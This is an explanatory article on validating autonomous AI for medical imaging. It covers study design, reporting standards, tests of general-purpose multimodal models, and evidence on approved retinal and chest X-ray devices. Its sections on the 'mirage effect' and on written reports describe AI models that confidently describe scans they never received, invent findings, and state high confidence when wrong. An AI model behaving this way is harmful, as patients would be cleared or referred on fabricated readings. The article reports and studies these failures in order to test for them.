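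A local test can easily give false reassurance about missed disease. Among 1,000 consecutive scans at 1% prevalence, about ten people have the disease. If the software finds all ten, its true sensitivity could still be as low as about 70%. The same 1,000 scans would measure a specificity of 90% to within 2 percentage points, so the test is much better at detecting too many false positives. To measure sensitivity more precisely, the site can add confirmed cases from its own archive, scanned on its own machines. If the software finds 57 of 60 such cases, its sensitivity for cases like these is probably between 86% and 98%.

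The site should set its conditions for going live in advance, such as a maximum share of scans flagged and a minimum number of archive cases found. It should then use exactly the version it tested, and test again after a software update or when it gets a new scanner. Performance can drift even without these changes, so the site has to keep checking it after release.

### Reporting the study and judging its bias

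Readers can detect most of these errors only if the researchers describe what they did. STARD, a reporting standard for diagnostic accuracy studies, now has an AI version, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025). *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the plan for that work, explains that much of the evidence on diagnostic algorithms had been published without AI-specific guidance, which made studies hard to appraise and compare. Developers can use the guideline as a checklist while writing the protocol, when they can still collect whatever is missing.

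Full reporting lets readers see a study's flaws and allow for them, but it does not make the study sound. Topcu's group followed the general STARD standard, and their study was still too small.

Reviewers can judge a study's design with QUADAS-3, which its developers at the University of Bristol recommend for systematic reviews of tests used in diagnosis, screening or staging. It replaces QUADAS-2, from 2011, which Vasilev's group combined with a version adapted for AI. Reviewers assess the risk of bias under four headings: participants, index test (the test under study), target condition and analysis. An enriched sample of obvious tumours raises concerns under participants, and a threshold chosen on the test set raises them under index test. Reference standards taken from old reports belong under target condition, and dropped images under analysis. Reviewers can now answer individual questions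 with "probably yes" or "probably no", and "no information" replaces "unclear", according to Whiting and colleagues.

The most important change here is that reviewers now judge each accuracy estimate separately instead of grading the whole study. A study that gives the definitive test only to flagged patients can still measure positive predictive value well, because the test establishes the true condition of everyone with a positive result. But its estimate of sensitivity may be badly wrong, and patients' safety depends on sensitivity in a rule-out system.

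## Testing general-purpose AI models that are sent scans

A dedicated device gives the same scan the same score every time, and the usual accuracy study relies on that. A general-purpose model returns text, which can change with the wording of the request or from one run to the next. The software around the model usually alters the image before the model receives it. The model may also give a plausible answer without using the image, because it has learned a great deal of medicine from text. A developer building a diagnostic service on such a model needs a separate test for each of these problems.

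### What happens to the image on the way

A CT scan records density on a scale of about 4,000 levels, but an ordinary image file has only 256 shades of grey. If software fits the whole scale into such a file, each shade covers about 16 levels. A liver tumour may differ from the tissue around it by only 30 levels or so, which is about two shades. To make such differences easier to see, the developer has to pick a window, a narrower band of densities spread across all 256 shades. A window that shows the liver well hides most of the detail in the lungs, so one scan may need several versions.

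A CT or MRI scan can also contain hundreds of slices, and many tests of AI models don't require the model to search them. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 180 cases, each reduced to a single image that radiologists had chosen because it clearly showed the disease. An autonomous system would have to find that image without a radiologist's help.

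*A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 with the patient's history alone, with the history and slices that a radiologist had selected, and with the history and the whole scan as video frames. Every model scored higher with the selected slices than with the history alone. Only eight models could take every frame of the video, and all eight scored between 5% and 31% lower with the video than with the selected slices. A radiologist had also set the greyscale window for each video, so a fully automatic system might do worse still.

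Some developers use models as agents that operate other software. *ABRA* (2026) tested ten models in a radiology image viewer, where they marked lesions and assigned breast-imaging categories. Outcome scores for marking lesions ranged from 0.69 to 1.00 when the benchmark supplied the correct findings, but only from 0 to 0.25 when the models had to read the images themselves. Showing that an agent can open the right scan and file a tidy result is therefore no evidence that it can read the scan.

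The developer should save the exact file that the model receives and have a radiologist look at it. If the radiologist cannot see the lesion in that file, the model will probably miss it too. The developer can then run the same confirmed cases twice, once with the live system's image preparation and once with slices that a radiologist picked. The difference between the two results shows how much sensitivity is lost by having no radiologist at that step.

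### When the image never arrives

If an upload fails or a bug drops the image from a request, a general-purpose model may describe a scan it has not received. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the mirage effect. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories ranging from chest X-rays to licence plates, and sent them without any image to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models described visual details with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a routine instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. These rates are approximate because GPT-5 judged whether each answer noted that the image was missing.

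Many of the invented answers were medical. GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality on a chest X-ray that nobody had sent. Gemini 2.5 Pro described diabetic damage in a missing photograph of a retina, and Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke from a missing MRI. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing image. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single answers, but diseases together outnumbered them, and urgent ones such as heart attack and melanoma came up often. False diagnoses like these would send healthy people to hospital if the model decided referrals, and GPT-5's answer would clear a patient whose X-ray never reached the model if it were used to rule out disease.

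The models detected the missing image more often in the companies' own chat apps than through the programming interfaces that developers use. But a line stating that the message had one attachment brought the invented answers back, and a developer's software may well add such a line automatically.

To test whether a model will give a diagnosis without a suitable scan, the developer can send requests with no image, a black image, a damaged file or a scan of the wrong body part. Any confident diagnosis counts as a failure. The surrounding software should also check that the right number of readable images has arrived before it calls the model.

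### Scoring well without looking

The mirage effect can also inflate test scores. Asadi's group tested four models on six sets of questions about images or video, three of them medical, using the same wording with and without the images. Without images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original scores on average. The group reports that the score without images was larger than the gain from adding them for every model and question set.

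The question format explains part of this result. One of the medical sets has only yes/no questions, so guessing would get half of them right and the images could add at most the other half. Sets with five options per question are more informative because guessing gets only 20% right. The table shows the results for one such set, the 2,000-question MedXpertQA-MM. The percentages without images come from the researchers' counts of correct answers.

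| Model | Without images | With images | Gain | With images, on the 514 questions no model got right without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 66% | 22 points | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49% | 66% | 17 points | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 78% | 40 points | 52% |

All three models did far better than chance without images. By these counts, though, adding the images raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by slightly more than it had scored without them, so the general finding does not quite hold for that model. Some of the questions also ask about treatment or basic science, which a model with enough medical knowledge might answer from the text alone.

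The last column shows the results after the researchers removed every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without images. This removed about three quarters of the questions. That share overstates how many could be answered from the text alone, because if three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about half the questions.

The researchers also trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the images. On a held-out test from the same collection, it beat the leading models that were given the X-rays, and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions must therefore contain patterns that point to the right answer. If a supplier claims that its model outperforms radiologists, the hospital should ask what the model scored without the images.

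### Removing and swapping the image

A developer should therefore rerun every accuracy test with the image removed and the request otherwise unchanged. GPT-5.1 scored lower on most kinds of question when Asadi's group told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they removed the image without saying so. A test that announces the missing image would underestimate how much the model gets from the text.

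Another check is to swap the image for another patient's. Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), in *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, ran both checks on the 94 usable image questions from the 2025 examination. The questions are not publicly available online, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training.

| Correct answers out of 94 | Right images | No images | Images from another question |
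|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 72 | 65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 73 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 76 | 71 |

Gemini 3 Pro clearly used the images, since it got 11 more questions right with them and did worse when given the wrong images. The other two models gained almost nothing from the images on these questions, although Claude Opus 4.5 gained 6 points on the larger set of 327 questions from four years of examinations. On the 2025 examination, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% without any images, while five radiologists who had recently passed it averaged 72% with the images when they reproduced their answers three months later.

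A model can also give the right answer despite reading the scan badly. One question showed an ovarian cyst with a nodule in its wall that looked like cancer but was harmless. All four models in the study chose the right diagnosis, but GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 never mentioned the nodule, and GPT-5.1 put the cyst on the wrong side of the body.

A developer can use a clinic's own cases to test how much a model relies on the image, by swapping in X-rays from healthy people. Suppose the model receives the request form with each chest X-ray and flags 85 of 100 patients with pneumonia and 20 of 100 without it. The developer then resends the forms of the 100 patients with pneumonia, each with a healthy person's X-ray. If the image alone decided the answer, the model would flag about 20 of them. If it flags 60, most of its apparent sensitivity comes from words such as "fever and cough" on the form.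 Radiologists also use the patient's history, but a doctor who orders an X-ray already knows that the patient has a cough and wants to know what the image adds.

*Just how sure are you* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) combines two changes to multiple-choice tests. The first replaces the image with a black one. The second shuffles the answer options and swaps the wrong ones for options from similar questions, so that a model that has memorised which options tend to go together loses that advantage.

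### Wording and repeated runs

A model can give a different answer for the same scan when the request changes. In the study by von der Stück and colleagues, adding the patient's age, sex and main complaint raised average accuracy from 10.6% to 24.0%, but it also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones. The models often based their justifications on the symptoms without pointing to anything in the image. These models date from early 2025 or before. Newer models are much more accurate, but Asadi's group found that models from late 2025 were similarly sensitive to small additions to the request.

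PSF-Med, a benchmark, measures how often a model changes its answer when a yes/no question about a chest X-ray is reworded. It uses the 500 hardest questions from a much larger pool, so its flip rates do not apply to ordinary scans. It also leaves out answers that its software cannot read as yes or no. In a live system, each of those answers would leave a patient without a result, so the developer has to count them as abstentions. Code that marks text answers needs checking as carefully as the model. An earlier version of the benchmark's scripts recorded "yes" as the correct answer to every question, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

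Two wordings of a question can have the same accuracy and still disagree about individual patients. If each wording flags 200 of 1,000 scans but only 130 scans are flagged by both, 140 patients would get a different result depending on the wording. The developer should run several wordings on the same scans, including a reversed one (asking whether the X-ray is normal, then whether it shows anything abnormal), and count the scans whose result changes.

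These models can answer the same request differently each time because they choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, but Asadi and colleagues could not set it to zero for OpenAI's reasoning models. Miki's group asked each model the 94 examination questions five times. Gemini 3 Pro gave the same answer all five times on 85% of the questions, GPT-5.1 on 78% and Claude Opus 4.5 on 76%. The questions were multiple choice, and a free-text diagnosis leaves more room for variation.

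Even if a model gets 80 of 100 cases right on each of two runs, it may have failed on different patients each time. The validation study should therefore report how many patients' results changed on the second run, separately for people with and without the condition.

### Radiology's Last Exam

The best-known test of general-purpose models on scans is *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025), from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. It uses 50 deliberately difficult cases (13 X-rays, 24 CT scans and 13 MRI scans), each with one unambiguous diagnosis that a reader could make from the image alone. Exact answers earned one point and partly correct answers earned half a point. Four board-certified radiologists averaged 83% and four trainees averaged 45%. The best model, GPT-5, scored 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29% and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%.

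The researchers tested those models in August 2025, and the result was out of date by November. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports how Google's new model, Gemini 3 Pro, did on the same 50 cases. It scored 51% in a single run through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface, with 29.5, 26 and 30 points out of 50. It correctly diagnosed an appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a different bowel problem, locating the appendix and describing the swelling around it.

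RadLE 2.0, from 2026, has 200 cases and also tests whether a model is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, each answer comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A correct high-confidence answer earns full points, a wrong high-confidence answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000. The best of the 16 models, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

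These scores are not percentages of correct diagnoses. The maximum works out at 10 points per case, so a fully confident answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of:

10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20p − 10

An answer's expected score is positive only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. A reader who got 100 of the 200 cases right and was fully confident in all 200 answers would score zero, while one who answered the same 100 correctly and said "I don't know" to the rest would score 1,000, more than the radiologists did.

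The ranking therefore depends on how the test is scored. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to the radiologists'. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at identifying which cases to refer to a human. Several models would have scored much better by answering "I don't know" more often, especially the open-weight ones and those trained for medicine, which attempted nearly every case.

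For an autonomous system, the handover result is the most relevant of the three, since the system has to decide which scans to pass to a clinician. But the break-even point of 50% comes from the scoring rule and has no medical basis. If a missed cancer does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, clearing a scan with a 49% probability of cancer would be reckless, even though it would score well on the benchmark if the scan turned out to be normal.

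Newer versions of several of these models have come out since, so 758 is not a ceiling.

### Hard cases and normal scans

A test with no normal scans cannot measure specificity. Every case in the first RadLE had a diagnosis, so a model that never called a scan normal was not penalized for it.

Suppose a clinic takes 10,000 X-rays, of which 1,000 are abnormal, and 50 of the abnormal ones are as hard as the RadLE cases. A model that finds 57% of the hard cases and 95% of the other abnormal ones finds about 931 in total. If it matched the radiologists' 83% on the hard cases, it would find 13 more. A false-positive rate of 13.5% on the 9,000 normal X-rays would produce 1,215 false alarms, and a rate of 40.7% would produce 3,663, which is 2,448 more. The benchmark measures accuracy on the hard cases but doesn't measure the false-positive rate.

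Those two false-positive rates come from Arun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance and Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*. They uploaded 257 bone X-rays to three publicly available chatbots, with no patient details, and asked each chatbot whether the X-ray was normal, whether it showed a tumour, which tumour, and how confident it was. By subtraction, 81 of the X-rays were normal.

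| Chatbot | Tumours missed | Normal X-rays called abnormal | Correct tumour type | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 24.8% | 13.5% | 52.6% | 85.4% |
| X-ray Interpreter (GPT-4.1) | 29.9% | 40.7% | 36.2% | 91.1% |
| X-ray Interpreter (Gemini) | 6.6% | 25.9% | 56.1% | 88.6% |

The Gemini-based chatbot missed the fewest tumours but reported a tumour on 12.3% of the normal X-rays. If one X-ray in 1,000 showed a bone tumour, this chatbot would report about 130 false tumours for every real one it found. The other two chatbots reported no tumours on the normal X-rays, but there were only 81 of these, so their true false-positive rate could still be about 4%. The X-rays came from a public teaching website, so the models may have been trained on some of them. The prompt also mentioned bone tumours, which may have made the chatbots more likely to report one.

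Some radiology examinations include normal scans. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of a model that drafts radiology reports, describes a simulation of a British examination for radiologists. In the older version of that examination, candidates reported 30 X-rays in 35 minutes, about half of them normal, and needed 54 of 60 points, or 27 correct answers. A candidate could pass after calling three of 15 normal X-rays abnormal, which is a specificity of 80%. At 1% prevalence, that specificity would produce 1,980 false alarms per 10,000 scans. The examiners replaced this part of the examination in 2025, and the developers' simulation of the new format uses 25 abnormal cases.

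To learn how a model behaves in a screening programme or a family doctor's clinic, a developer has to run it on consecutive scans from that setting. That requires thousands of normal scans, which are easy to collect because hospitals have so many.

### Stated confidence

The bone X-ray results suggest that the raw confidence percentage a chatbot gives with its diagnosis is of little use as a score to apply a threshold to. The least accurate chatbot gave the highest confidence, and all three averaged between 85% and 91%. The comparison is slightly unfair because the average confidence also covers normal X-rays, which have no tumour type to get wrong.

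All three chatbots stated higher confidence when they reported no tumour than when they reported one, which is more worrying for a rule-out system. The GPT-4.1 chatbot's stated confidence averaged 96% when it reported no tumour and 84% when it reported one, although it missed three tumours in ten. A system that cleared patients whenever this chatbot reported no tumour with at least 95% confidence could miss many of those tumours.

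Of the two problems a model's stated confidence can have, only poor calibration is easy to fix. Senoglu and colleagues measured calibration in two small open models as the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On the hardest of their three question sets, Google's medical model MedGemma answered 24% of questions correctly, and the gap was about 66 percentage points. After the researchers trained it to state its confidence more accurately, the gap fell to 18 points.

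The other problem is discrimination, which is whether the model states higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. Senoglu's group measured this with the area under the ROC curve. On the same question set, the area was 0.49 before the extra training and 0.51 after it, no better than guessing. The model had learned to state lower confidence, but its confidence still did not distinguish its correct answers from its mistakes. On an easier set, the training raised the area from 0.63 to 0.93, so the approach can work where the model already has some skill.

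Developers who use a commercial model usually cannot retrain it this way. They can plot the model's stated confidence against its correctness on their own cases. If the two are unrelated, no confidence threshold will separate its correct answers from its wrong ones.

### Errors in written reports

Some systems write a whole report, which can contain many errors. In RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, the Stanford radiologist Eun Kyoung Hong describes a comparison of four models that write chest X-ray reports: two agent-based models, one built for radiology reports and one general model. Depending on the model, 28% to 67% of reports were acceptable and 5% to 55% contained hallucinations. Hong defines a hallucination as any mention of something that was not in the model's input, such as an earlier scan that never took place.

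Hong estimates from other published studies that 15% to 20% of generated reports contain a hallucination or an unsupported statement. She expects developers to solve the problem soon, and the oldest figures look outdated. The seven models that von der Stück's group tested fabricated findings in 74% of readings. But error rates ranged from 5% to 55% in a single comparison, so a buyer cannot apply one model's rate to another.

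Acceptability is also a poor measure of safety. In another study that Hong cites, radiologists accepted 64% of more than 1,500 AI-written reports without changes. But a radiologist might reject a report over its style, or accept one that misses a faint nodule. Writing "no change since the previous X-ray" when there was no previous X-ray is worse than clumsy wording, because it makes a new shadow look old and harmless.

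To test a report-writing system, a radiologist can list the findings on each scan that would change the patient's care. A second person, who does not know which system wrote the report, then marks each finding as reported, missed, or reported with the wrong location or severity, and counts any reported findings that are not on the scan. For normal scans, the most useful number is the share of reports with at least one invented finding serious enough to lead to another test. Another AI model can mark thousands of reports if people check a random sample of its work.

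### Turning the answers into a score

A developer can take three steps, each with limits, to get a general-purpose model to produce a score that works like a dedicated device's.

The first step is to fix the question put to the model. It should name one condition and allow only a few answers ("yes", "no" or "cannot assess"). The question, model version, settings and image preparation should stay the same for every patient. As with a threshold, the developer should choose the wording using one group of patients and test it on another. Because each question covers only one condition, a system that looks for 14 findings needs 14 questions, and every extra question adds false alarms.

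The second step is to ask the same question several times and use the share of "yes" answers as the score. With ten runs, the score can take 11 values. If the model answers "yes" half the time on a particular scan, ten runs will typically put the share within about 16 percentage points of that, and 40 runs within 8. Repetition reduces random variation, but it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time. In Miki's study, a majority vote over five runs was no more accurate than a single run. Averaging the confidence that a model states can widen the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. In Senoglu's comparison, one such method widened MedGemma's average gap from 42 points to 55, while another, which asks with different degrees of caution and combines the answers, narrowed it to 28.

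Some providers also report the probability the model assigned to each word. The probability of "yes" gives a finer score from a single run, but Senoglu's group cites evidence that these probabilities become less reliable after a model is trained to fit human preferences.

The third step is calibration on local cases. In an invented example, a clinic has 2,000 consecutive X-rays with a trustworthy reference standard, and 200 of the patients have the condition. The developer asks the model the fixed question ten times about each X-ray.

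| "Yes" answers out of 10 | With the condition | Without it | Share with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 4 to 8 | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| 1 to 3 | 16 | 184 | 8% |
| 0 | 24 | 1,376 | 1.7% |

The last column converts the model's answers into probabilities. A scan with five "yes" answers has about a 20% chance of showing the condition, even though 50% of the answers were "yes". The developer can use these probabilities to set one threshold, or two thresholds between which the system abstains, and can correct the probabilities if the system is used where the condition's prevalence is different.

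The bottom row shows the main weakness of the method. The model never answered "yes" for 24 of the 200 ill patients, so even a system that flags a scan after a single "yes" has a sensitivity of only 88%, with a specificity of 76%. To reach 95% sensitivity, it would have to flag some of the scans with no "yes" answers, which all have the same score. A dedicated device with a continuous score usually lets the developer keep lowering the threshold. More runs would help with scans on which the model occasionally answers "yes", but not with those on which it always answers "no". If it answers "yes" 5% of the time, the chance of at least one "yes" is 40% in ten runs and 64% in 20. Asking for a probability instead of "yes" or "no" may spread the scores out, if the stated probabilities distinguish ill patients from others at all.

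Local cases are useful for testing because the model is unlikely to have seen them in training, as long as the hospital has not published them. The scans have to be sent to the provider's system, so the developer must first check that the provider's terms of use allow it. The calibration holds only for the exact model, question and image preparation that produced it, and a provider may update a model without announcing it. The clinic should therefore keep a fixed set of these scans, rerun them regularly and compare the new answers with the old ones.

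## How approved autonomous devices have performed

The autonomous devices on the market are designed for specific tasks, so an ordinary accuracy study can test them without the extra checks that a general-purpose model needs. The evidence for them varies widely. Researchers tested the retinal device in the kind of clinic it was built for, but most tests of chest X-ray software used archived images. In the largest mammogram studies, radiologists still read every exam.

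### Retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease

The FDA's authorisation of IDx-DR rested largely on one trial, which Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) describe in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The authors' affiliations include IDx, which made the device. The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no known diabetic eye disease at ten primary care sites. Existing clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training.

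The reference standard was much more thorough than the device's four pictures. Certified photographers took wide-angle stereoscopic photographs covering more than twice as much of the retina, and an OCT scan, which measures the thickness of the retina and shows swelling. Graders at a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin then decided who had more than mild disease, defined as level 35 or higher on a standard severity scale or swelling of the macula, in at least one eye. They graded 852 people.

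| | More than mild disease | Mild or no disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device refers | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Device clears | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Image quality too poor for a result | 10 | 23 | 33 |
| Total | 208 | 644 | 852 |

The device found 173 of 198 cases, excluding the 33 people without a result. After statistical adjustment, Abràmoff and colleagues reported 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% they had discussed with the FDA beforehand. The confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% target.

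The 33 unreadable cases affect accuracy less than they could have. If the clinic refers all of them, sensitivity is 88% and specificity 86%. If it refers none of them, sensitivity falls to 83%. To get readable images, about 65% of participants needed only one set of photographs, but 20% needed three retries and 24% needed drops to widen their pupils.

Another 40 people had no completed grading from the reading centre. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that sensitivity would be 80.7% if the device had been wrong about all of them. Of these people and the 33 unreadable cases combined, nearly half had a clouded lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with 10% of the people in the main analysis. They were also more often Black (47% against 28%) and 65 or older (48% against 31%). The researchers report no significant difference in race or mean age, but a simple comparison of these proportions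 suggests that the gaps are too large to be chance. The published figures do not show whether the camera or the reference test failed more often in these groups.

Most of the 25 missed cases were moderate. The device caught all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease, and 37 of the 38 whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. When people with swelling visible only on the OCT scan are included, it caught 47 of 51. Waiting for the next annual photograph is usually less risky for people with moderate disease, provided they come back for it.

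An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory test. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons for the ten-point drop in the trial. First, the experts in the laboratory test graded the same flat images that the software analysed, so neither could detect swelling that shows only in stereoscopic images. Second, clinic staff took the device's pictures in the trial, while experienced photographers took the reference ones. Third, the trial enrolled people as they came to the clinics instead of selecting images from a collection. Software with only laboratory results is likely to show a similar drop in clinics.

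The researchers also enriched the sample with 319 people whose blood sugar was less well controlled on average. About 32% of them had more than mild disease, compared with 19% of the other 500 people in the analysis. At a prevalence of 19%, a device this accurate would refer 169 of every 1,000 patients correctly and 75 wrongly, and would miss 25 who have more than mild disease. About 69% of its referrals would be correct.

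### False referrals and missed appointments

The share of correct referrals can be far lower in routine care. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* covers 1,051 consecutive patients photographed between April and December 2025. The study compared DAIRET, a triage tool that is not an approved autonomous device, with an ophthalmologist who graded the photographs without seeing its output. DAIRET flagged 271 people, of whom only 25 (9%) had disease that needed referral. Another 85 had mild disease, which needs only a yearly check, and 161 had none.

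DAIRET missed none of the 25 cases, but with so few cases its true sensitivity could be as low as 86%. Its specificity for referable disease was 76%, but low prevalence did more to reduce the share of its referrals that were correct, since only 2.4% of these patients had referable disease. If IDx-DR had been used on these patients with the accuracy it showed in its trial, about 19% of its referrals would have been correct.

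A smaller study of a portable camera, *Accuracy of portable artificial intelligence-supported fundus camera*, showed a similar pattern. Its software flagged all 17 people who needed referral and 46 of the 109 who did not. Both studies used software set to miss almost no one who needed referral, and eye clinics would have to see more people who did not need an appointment as a result.

DAIRET and IDx-DR both had lower specificity, and so gave more false alarms, in people under 65 than in older people. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest that a shiny membrane, common in younger retinas, can look like the fatty deposits that diabetes leaves. A clinic with many young patients should expect more needless referrals than the trial average implies.

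A correct referral helps only if the patient goes. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* summarises two randomised trials that measured attendance. In the ACCESS trial, all the young people with diabetes who were offered an autonomous AI exam during a diabetes appointment completed it, compared with 22% of those who received a conventional referral and some education. Of those with an abnormal AI result, 64% then saw an eye specialist.

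The other trial took place in Rwanda. According to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review of AI in diabetic eye disease, software screened 827 people and 275 of them met the criteria for referral. The researchers gave some of these patients the result immediately and told the others after a person had graded the images. Of those told immediately, 51.5% went to see a specialist, compared with 39.6% of the others.

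Missed follow-up appointments can prevent more diagnoses than the software's errors do. Out of 100 people with disease, a device as sensitive as IDx-DR refers 87. At the attendance rate in ACCESS, 56 of them reach a specialist, and at the Rwandan rate, 45. These totals are rough because the figures come from very different populations, but both are well above the 22 in 100 who had an eye exam after a conventional referral in ACCESS. A clinic could get more patients diagnosed by booking the specialist's appointment before the patient leaves than by buying slightly more accurate software.

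IDx-DR's performance in daily use is harder to judge. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics, which measures sales, not accuracy. In a national programme in Thailand, software assessed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, with 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity for sight-threatening disease. However, retina specialists re-read the images, so the software was not operating autonomously.

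### Chest X-rays that software reports as normal

ChestLink, Oxipit's rule-out system for chest X-rays, received its European certificate in March 2022. AuntMinnie's *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows* identifies it as the commercial tool in the Danish study of 1,529 patients, which was published in 2023.

ChestLink missed few abnormalities but would have saved very little work. It correctly cleared 7.8% of all the X-rays and 11.6% of those from outpatients, so radiologists would still have read more than nine in ten overall. ChestLink identified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports identified only 72.3%. Part of that gap may exist because radiologists leave out minor findings they consider irrelevant.

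The Danish X-rays came from an archive, so the software's errors affected nobody's care. According to RSNA, the researchers suggested a larger prospective study in which radiologists would still review the X-rays the software had reported. Neither of the two prospective studies that Vasilev and colleagues found for their review used ChestLink. The software was certified more than four years ago, but the best published evidence of its accuracy is still a retrospective test.

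RSNA's *Using AI to Exclude Pathology on X-rays* describes a second study by Plesner's group, in which other software could have cleared more X-rays, amounting to more than half of the normal ones or over 20% of all chest X-rays at the hospitals. Plesner said that the rate of clinically relevant errors would have been lower than with current practice. However, the software's share of critical misses was no higher than the 1.1% in radiologists' reports only when its threshold was set for a sensitivity of 95.4% or more. Plesner wanted a prospective trial at one of the suggested thresholds before any wide use.

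The Dutch study *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* shows most clearly how the decision threshold affects the severity of missed findings. It sorts the abnormal X-rays by the clinical importance of each finding.

| Most serious finding | X-rays | Cleared at the cautious threshold | Cleared at the default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically irrelevant | 332 | 45 | 202 |
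| Clinically relevant | 339 | 11 | 81 |
| Urgent | 501 | 4 | 28 |

At the cautious threshold, the software missed none of the 19 critical cases. It missed four urgent cases, including a mass near the root of the lung that a CT scan confirmed and an apparent nodule that proved to be a lymph node. At the default threshold, which the manufacturer had chosen for finding abnormalities, it missed seven times as many urgent cases. A hospital that bought the software to assist its radiologists and then switched it to autonomous reporting without changing the threshold would have made a serious mistake.

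### What the pooled figures hide

Vasilev and colleagues pooled 11 studies of such software and reported a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 94.8%. They concluded that such AI systems "are ready to be implemented in clinical practice". Although the lowest sensitivity was 66.7%, the pooled figure is a reasonable summary of most of the studies, unlike the pooled specificity.

One study supplied two sets of images, so the review contains 12 estimates of specificity. From lowest to highest, they are 28%, 38%, 48%, 60%, 69%, 71%, 71%, 73%, 79%, 98%, 100% and 100%, which gives a median of 71%. The reviewers call 94.8% the median, but it looks like an average on the log-odds scale that this kind of pooling normally uses, where results very close to 100% have a very large effect. A simple average on that scale is 94%, or 69% without the two studies at 100%.

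Those two studies therefore determine the headline number. In the Indian study of about a million X-rays, the software cleared 99.8% of them and produced only four false positives, but it missed 1,011 of 3,033 abnormal X-rays. Software that clears almost every scan will produce few false positives, and a rule-out system that misses a third of abnormal scans is unsafe whatever its specificity. The Moscow study, whose first author also led the review, found no false positives among 575,549 X-rays.

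Some of the smaller entries also look wrong, because the reviewers had to derive most of the counts from published percentages. For the Dutch study, they list 225 abnormal X-rays out of 1,670, but the breakdown in the Dutch paper adds up to 1,191 abnormal ones. They also report that the software cleared 53% of X-rays, while the Dutch figures imply that it cleared about 19% of all X-rays, or about 53% of the normal ones. The reviewers seem to have mistaken the share of normal X-rays for the share of all X-rays, which makes the software appear to clear nearly three times as many as it did.

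### How a study recorded no false positives

In the Moscow study, which ran from May to September 2024, three commercial programs sorted X-rays from routine preventive check-ups into "normal" and "not normal". Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues (2025) reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations* that the sorting was fully correct in 99.95% of cases.

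A later paper by the same group, *The feasibility of double automated reading of chest radiographic screening results* (Bazhin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026), explains why the review had no false positives. The programs classed 315,491 X-rays as normal, and expert checks found abnormalities on 411 of these. The programs flagged the other 260,058 X-rays, which is exactly the number of true positives in the review, so the review counted every flag as correct.

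The definition of "not normal" made this easier to overlook. It covered any deviation, including changes due to age, harmless features present from birth and traces of old operations, so almost any flag on an older adult could be justified. The researchers had also set the programs for maximum sensitivity and treated specificity as unimportant. That makes sense if a radiologist reads every flagged scan, but it means the study was not designed to measure false alarms.

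The review also defined "abnormal" more strictly for cleared X-rays than for flagged ones. The programs cleared 411 abnormal X-rays, but the review counted only the 290 with clinically significant findings as misses. It counted the other 121, mostly healed fractures and calcified spots, as correctly cleared. A healed fracture would have counted as a true positive if a program had flagged it.

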